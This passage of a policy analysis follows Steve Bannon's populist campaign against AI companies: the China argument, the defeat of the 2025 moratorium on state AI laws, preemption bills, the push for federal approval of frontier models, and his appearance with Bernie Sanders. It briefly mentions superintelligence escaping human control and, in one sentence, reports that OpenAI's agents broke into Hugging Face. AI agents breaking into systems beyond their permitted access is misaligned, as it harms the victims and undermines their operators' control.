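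Bannon thinks the companies use this argument to get favours. He told The Harvard Salient that the "oligarchs" pointed to China when they wanted to stop Lina Khan, Joe Biden's competition regulator, from breaking them up, and when they wanted a $500 billion bailout. Later in the interview he put the bailout at "$500 million", and he did not say who had asked for either sum. The larger figure may come from Stargate, a data-centre project announced in January 2025, but its backers said they would pay for it with private money.

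In January 2026 Bannon also accused the "Broligarchs" of hypocrisy. He told Mitchell that they wanted to supply China with "the entire ecosystem" of AI while assuring Washington that there was no risk. A company that calls China a mortal threat and also wants to sell it advanced chips does need to explain the inconsistency. But Bannon treats chipmakers and the companies that build AI models as one group, although their interests differ. A company may also be right about the threat from China even if it profits from making that argument.

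His demand to separate the two economies is a more serious answer, because America's lead depends on how fast both countries move. If safety rules delayed American companies by three months and a ban on chip sales delayed Chinese companies by six, the United States would be further ahead than before. The claim that any regulation at home must help China is therefore wrong. Hawley reasons in much the same way. He told Mitchell that to beat China, the United States should "constrain their ability to leverage our own technology".

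Whether Bannon's calculation holds in practice depends on how much China needs American technology. China has its own engineers and chip makers, and restrictions give it a reason to rely on them. Denying China chips would slow its companies, but Bannon's proposal at NatCon to expel Chinese nationals could help them, because it would send trained researchers from American laboratories home to work for them.

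Sankar's version of the China argument is harder for Bannon to dismiss because it is about manufacturing, which Bannon also wants to bring back. Sankar wrote that manufacturing productivity was growing by 6 per cent a year in China and 0.4 per cent in the United States, and that American workers would lose unless they had AI and automation. Tariffs can keep Chinese goods out, and chip controls can slow Chinese AI, but neither makes an American factory more productive. The day after Bannon's speech, Fred Bauer similarly argued in UnHerd (2025) that the movement as a whole needed technology to rebuild industry. But this is an argument for putting AI in factories, which a state could welcome while also regulating chatbots for children.

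Miller's proposal that the two countries agree to stop racing depends on his view that whichever country built superintelligence would lose control of it, so neither had anything to gain by getting there first. In his talk he called the AI itself the only possible winner. He argued that once both governments understood this, neither would be tempted to cheat.

The logic holds if both governments are convinced that nobody can control superintelligence. If one thinks it has a fair chance of controlling it, that government has a reason to build in secret, and the other has a reason to fear that it will. An agreement would then need inspections, which would be hard to arrange between countries that had cut most of their ties. Bannon's plan could preserve an American lead, but it would make Miller's plan harder to carry out.

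### How much of the hostility is political

Some of the right's anger at technology companies predates the AI boom. Ball told Nguyen that it went back to a belief that the companies were colluding to silence conservatives, which he said was accurate "for a long time". Bannon has a personal grievance. He told The Harvard Salient that Spotify, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had all banned War Room.

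Miller's appeal to conservatives started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. One commenter doubted conservatives would be reliable allies. The commenter wrote that many of their complaints amounted to saying AI disagreed with them politically, which a company could fix by training a conservative model. Musk's Grok was already an attempt at this. The commenter also thought the movement followed Trump above all, and that much of its opposition to AI would vanish if he decided AI was good. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI safety, and whether the commenter's views came mostly from the news.

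That was a fair question about the commenter's evidence, but it did not show that the prediction was wrong. Grok's reception partly supports both sides. Ball told Nguyen that social conservatives had trusted Grok more than other models, which suggests that politics matters to them. But he said they turned against it when Musk released sexual chatbots, so a model with the right politics could still offend them in other ways.

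The prediction about Trump has been less accurate, at least for the movement's leaders. Trump has sided with the AI companies, while Bannon and Hawley have continued to oppose them. Bannon's main arguments would still apply if chatbots became conservative, since a conservative model could do a junior analyst's work just as well and would still belong to a large company. Miller's warning that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist" values would be much weaker.

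Another LessWrong reader, Kaj Sotala, liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives but thought Miller's talk demonised everyone connected with AI, including people working to make it safe. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have". Ball had seen the same attitude at NatCon and thought it left little room for discussion. He told Nguyen he was happy to debate how to make chatbots safer for children, but not with people who wanted "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". Bannon often talks like one of them, but legislators can at least bargain over his complaints about jobs and corporate power.

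## The campaign to keep state AI laws and to restrain AI companies

When Bannon warned Trump about "AI amnesty" at NatCon, he was repeating a slogan from a Senate fight he had won two months earlier. His partner in that fight was Mike Davis, who heads the conservative legal group Article III Project and is close enough to the administration to text its officials. They wanted to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, and Congress still has not overridden them. Bannon has since gone further and asked the federal government to require its approval before companies release the most powerful models.

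### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from passing new AI laws or enforcing existing ones. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea of a moratorium in 2024, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, promoted it in the Senate. The fullest account of the moratorium's defeat is Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, which The Verge published in July 2025.

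Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted on June 3 that she had voted for the 940-page bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. Her threat mattered because Republicans had a very small majority in the House.

Marsha Blackburn had been the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. In the last weekend of June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and spared certain state laws on child safety. A state that broke the moratorium would lose access to a $500 million fund for AI development, which may have come out of money for rural broadband. Shared equally, the fund would give each state $10 million, which California could easily forgo but a poor rural state might not. Bannon said Cruz was making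 Republican states choose between protecting people from AI and getting them online.

Davis explained the slogan to Nguyen during that fight. He said AI "oligarchs" wanted to steal copyrights, harm children for profit and silence conservatives, and asked why they should be given "10 years of AI amnesty". The word "amnesty" was partly fair, because Congress had written no general AI rules to replace the state rules that companies would have escaped. But copyright in the United States is federal law, so a ban on state AI laws would not have stopped an author from suing an AI company for copying books.

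### The day of the vote

At 8 a.m. on Monday, June 30, Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of War Room. Bannon hesitated. He disliked the moratorium, but his listeners had plenty else in the bill to call about, and he assumed Blackburn's compromise had settled the matter. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original.

They spent the day attacking it on air. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. Nobody else seems to have verified his figures, but they are small enough to be believable. If every contact had gone to a Republican, the party's 53 senators would have received about 170 each. That would keep an office's phones busy for a day, though the people making the contacts would be a tiny share of any state's voters.

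Bannon and Davis also worked in private. Bannon called Blackburn that morning, promised her his audience's support, and told her, "don't think you have to compromise." At about six in the evening, he announced on War Room that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Blackburn confirmed the change at eight and an hour later filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor.

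Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the moratorium, so Blackburn's switch gave her side 50 votes, assuming every Democrat joined them. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on to the amendment and gave it a majority. The moratorium's supporters could now only hope that Trump would endorse it and bring his loyalists back. He had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and a rumour spread that he would make a statement at one in the morning. Davis had been urging the White House to stay out of it, and no statement came.

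At around four o'clock on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it. Even Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, voted to remove it. The margin is therefore a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Once the amendment had 51 votes, the remaining Republicans could not have saved the moratorium, and voting to keep it would only have angered Bannon's audience.

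### Who deserves the credit

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, said it "basically went down the way" the two men described it on War Room. His institute sided with them, but the lobbyists did not and had little reason to flatter Bannon.

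Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, but the denial is weak evidence by itself because a senator would not want to appear to take orders from a broadcaster. Bannon's early announcement shows that he knew her decision before the public did, but not that he caused it. Blackburn also had good reasons to change her mind without him. She had opposed the moratorium before the compromise, and 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors had written to Senate Republican leaders against it.

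Bannon and Davis probably affected the timing. On Monday morning the compromise seemed to have enough votes, and Trump wanted the bill finished by July 4. Without a public revolt that day, the compromise might have passed before its opponents could organise. But Collins is unlikely to follow War Room, and nobody has established whether Trump stayed silent because of Davis's calls. Bannon and Davis turned existing opposition into a vote. Bannon claimed more than that when he called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI", a reference to the first battles of the American Revolution.

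### The case for one rulebook and the case for fifty

Supporters of preemption want a company to face one set of rules instead of fifty. An AI model is the same product in every state, but one state may require what another forbids. Even where the laws are compatible, the developer has to read them all, file the reports and change the product. Google can afford the lawyers more easily than a company with ten employees, so differing state laws could protect the firms Bannon wants to break up. A large state such as California can also end up making policy for people who cannot vote there, if companies find it cheaper to follow its rules nationwide.

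Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in December 2025 that the White House also considers light regulation necessary to win the race with China and keep the economy growing. The administration expects AI to make workers more productive and create jobs in construction, manufacturing and energy.

These are good arguments for a federal law, but the moratorium would mainly have stopped the states from regulating AI for years while Congress decided what to do, and Congress might have done nothing. Digital privacy is a discouraging precedent. As Nguyen pointed out, disagreement over preemption has helped prevent a federal privacy law, while companies have found the states' separate laws inconvenient but manageable. State laws also let legislators try different rules and copy what works. Alex Bores, a New York legislator then running for Congress, made the democratic case for state protection in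 NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, calling it "overwhelmingly popular".

Joe Allen, a War Room regular, defends state AI laws because they would burden companies, and he thinks slower development would be better for people. Most defenders of state laws say instead that the burden is tolerable. For Allen, fifty conflicting laws would be an advantage, while someone mainly concerned with protecting children could happily exchange them for one strict federal law.

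Allen's approach is an imprecise way to slow AI. A state ban on deepfake pornography doesn't delay anyone training a more powerful model, and paperwork might delay a small medical company more than OpenAI. He also helps opponents of state AI laws by conceding that these laws could obstruct the industry. His approach makes more sense as a stopgap for someone who has given up on federal action, but by 2026 Bannon was asking the federal government to act.

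### The executive order and the bills of 2026

In late 2025, after the Senate vote, Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Bannon and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, were among the critics, and Congress rejected the idea again. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* reports that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has also attacked the White House over a possible block on state laws.

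The administration then turned to executive action. A leaked draft order would have required states to limit their AI regulation to receive federal money, including internet grants. While the White House was reconsidering that draft, Bannon told Axios that courting "arrogant" technology companies was a trap for Trump. He predicted that the "tech bros" would be "the first to jump ship" once the midterm campaign became difficult. Republicans lost the House in November 2026, but a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the defeat is poor evidence that AI policy reduced their vote.

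Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Besides creating the task force to sue states, it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Senate compromise had put pressure on states in much the same way, but the order did not go through a vote in Congress. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. A state can keep enforcing its AI law until the task force persuades a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

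A state may still back down before a court rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the law with a version based mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since the legislature had amended the law before. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

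The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework it published in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A court would not have to agree with the FTC's statement.

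Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have gone furthest in Congress in seeking a compromise. Their 269-page draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This was a better offer than the 2025 moratorium because the companies would have taken on federal duties in return. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

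The FRONTIER Act, their later bill, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. In November Trahan proposed going further with what she calls "floor preemption," under which federal rules would be a minimum and any state law that protected people more would survive.

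A federal floor would suit anyone who wants strong protection, but a company could still face fifty sets of rules above it, which is the problem preemption is supposed to solve. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, it is not obvious whether a state law requiring public reports on a model's risks is more protective than a federal law requiring confidential ones.

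As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. Democrats take over the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the leading bill was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. The populists have kept what they won in July 2025, but they now depend partly on Democrats to keep it.

### From state laws to federal approval

Bannon was already asking for more than state laws in October 2025, the month after NatCon, when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it, and no state could enforce such a ban on the whole industry.

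In May 2026, Bannon joined more than 60 other Trump allies in signing a letter to the president, which Axios first reported. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the former Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised it. The signatories wanted the government to test the most powerful AI systems and decide whether companies could release them. They compared such systems to nuclear technology and aviation, saying AI could soon help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios.

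Van Beek and Michael Toscano also signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. It therefore brought together Bannon's populists, the pro-family camp and an institute that had worried about AI for years before most Republicans took an interest.

The comparison with aviation is useful up to a point. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the government has certified it, and few people think the manufacturer should make the final decision. But aviation regulators know what a safe aircraft has to do and have decades of accidents to learn from. Nobody has an equally reliable test for an AI model, so an official could reject a harmless model or certify a dangerous one.

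Bannon had also spent a year describing the White House technology office as captive to the industry, yet he now wanted the same administration to decide which models were safe. Axios reported that even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. On May 22 Fortune reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI.

The order that Trump did issue, in June, relied on voluntary review. It differs most from the system in the letter in the most important case, when a company expects its model to fail. Under a voluntary system that company can skip the review, whereas under the letter's system it could not release the model without permission. A careful company can still submit its model voluntarily and learn from the result. Voluntary review is also quicker to set up and less likely to keep a useful product off the market,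 but it does not meet Bannon's demand at NatCon to take the final decision away from Silicon Valley.

### On stage with Bernie Sanders

On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long event in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and several hundred people came. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and just before the event Dario Amodei of Anthropic had promised in an essay to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sam Altman and Musk endorsed the essay. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", according to the Bloomberg article *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026).

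Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control. Bannon then told the audience that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both men complained that a few very rich people were making the decisions. Bannon gave the companies little credit for wanting to slow down. He said they wanted to "socialize all the risk", including through future bailouts, and keep the profits.

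Sanders and Bannon disagreed about the remedy. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI and chips "today", before turning to regulation at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Doing both would be hard, since a government trying to cripple China's AI industry has little to offer China in return for a pause.

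Sanders also wanted Congress to act, and had announced a bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator was ready. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a lower standard than outperforming the best humans at nearly everything, and some models already on sale might meet it.

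Bannon's signature on the October statement commits him to something like the ban, but he did not endorse the bill in the reported parts of his speech. He thought legislation would be too complicated and take too long, and said, "This is going to have to be executive action" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*). The next morning, NPR broadcast an interview in which Inskeep (2026) asked him why AI development should slow down. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill since then.

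Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by that week (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*), but the House was about to leave Washington until after the elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that rushing to regulate would mean losing the race with China (NPR, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI*).

But executive action depended on Trump, who had rejected new federal limits the day before Bannon spoke. Bannon had blamed Trump's advisers for the 2025 White House dinner, an excuse that was harder to make once the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slower pace and Trump himself was refusing. An executive order would also face the objection Butler had raised to the order on state laws, because a president needs legal authority to impose new duties on companies. In 2023, Joe Biden relied on a defence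 production law for that authority when he ordered developers to report their safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and a later president could revoke the order Bannon wanted just as quickly.
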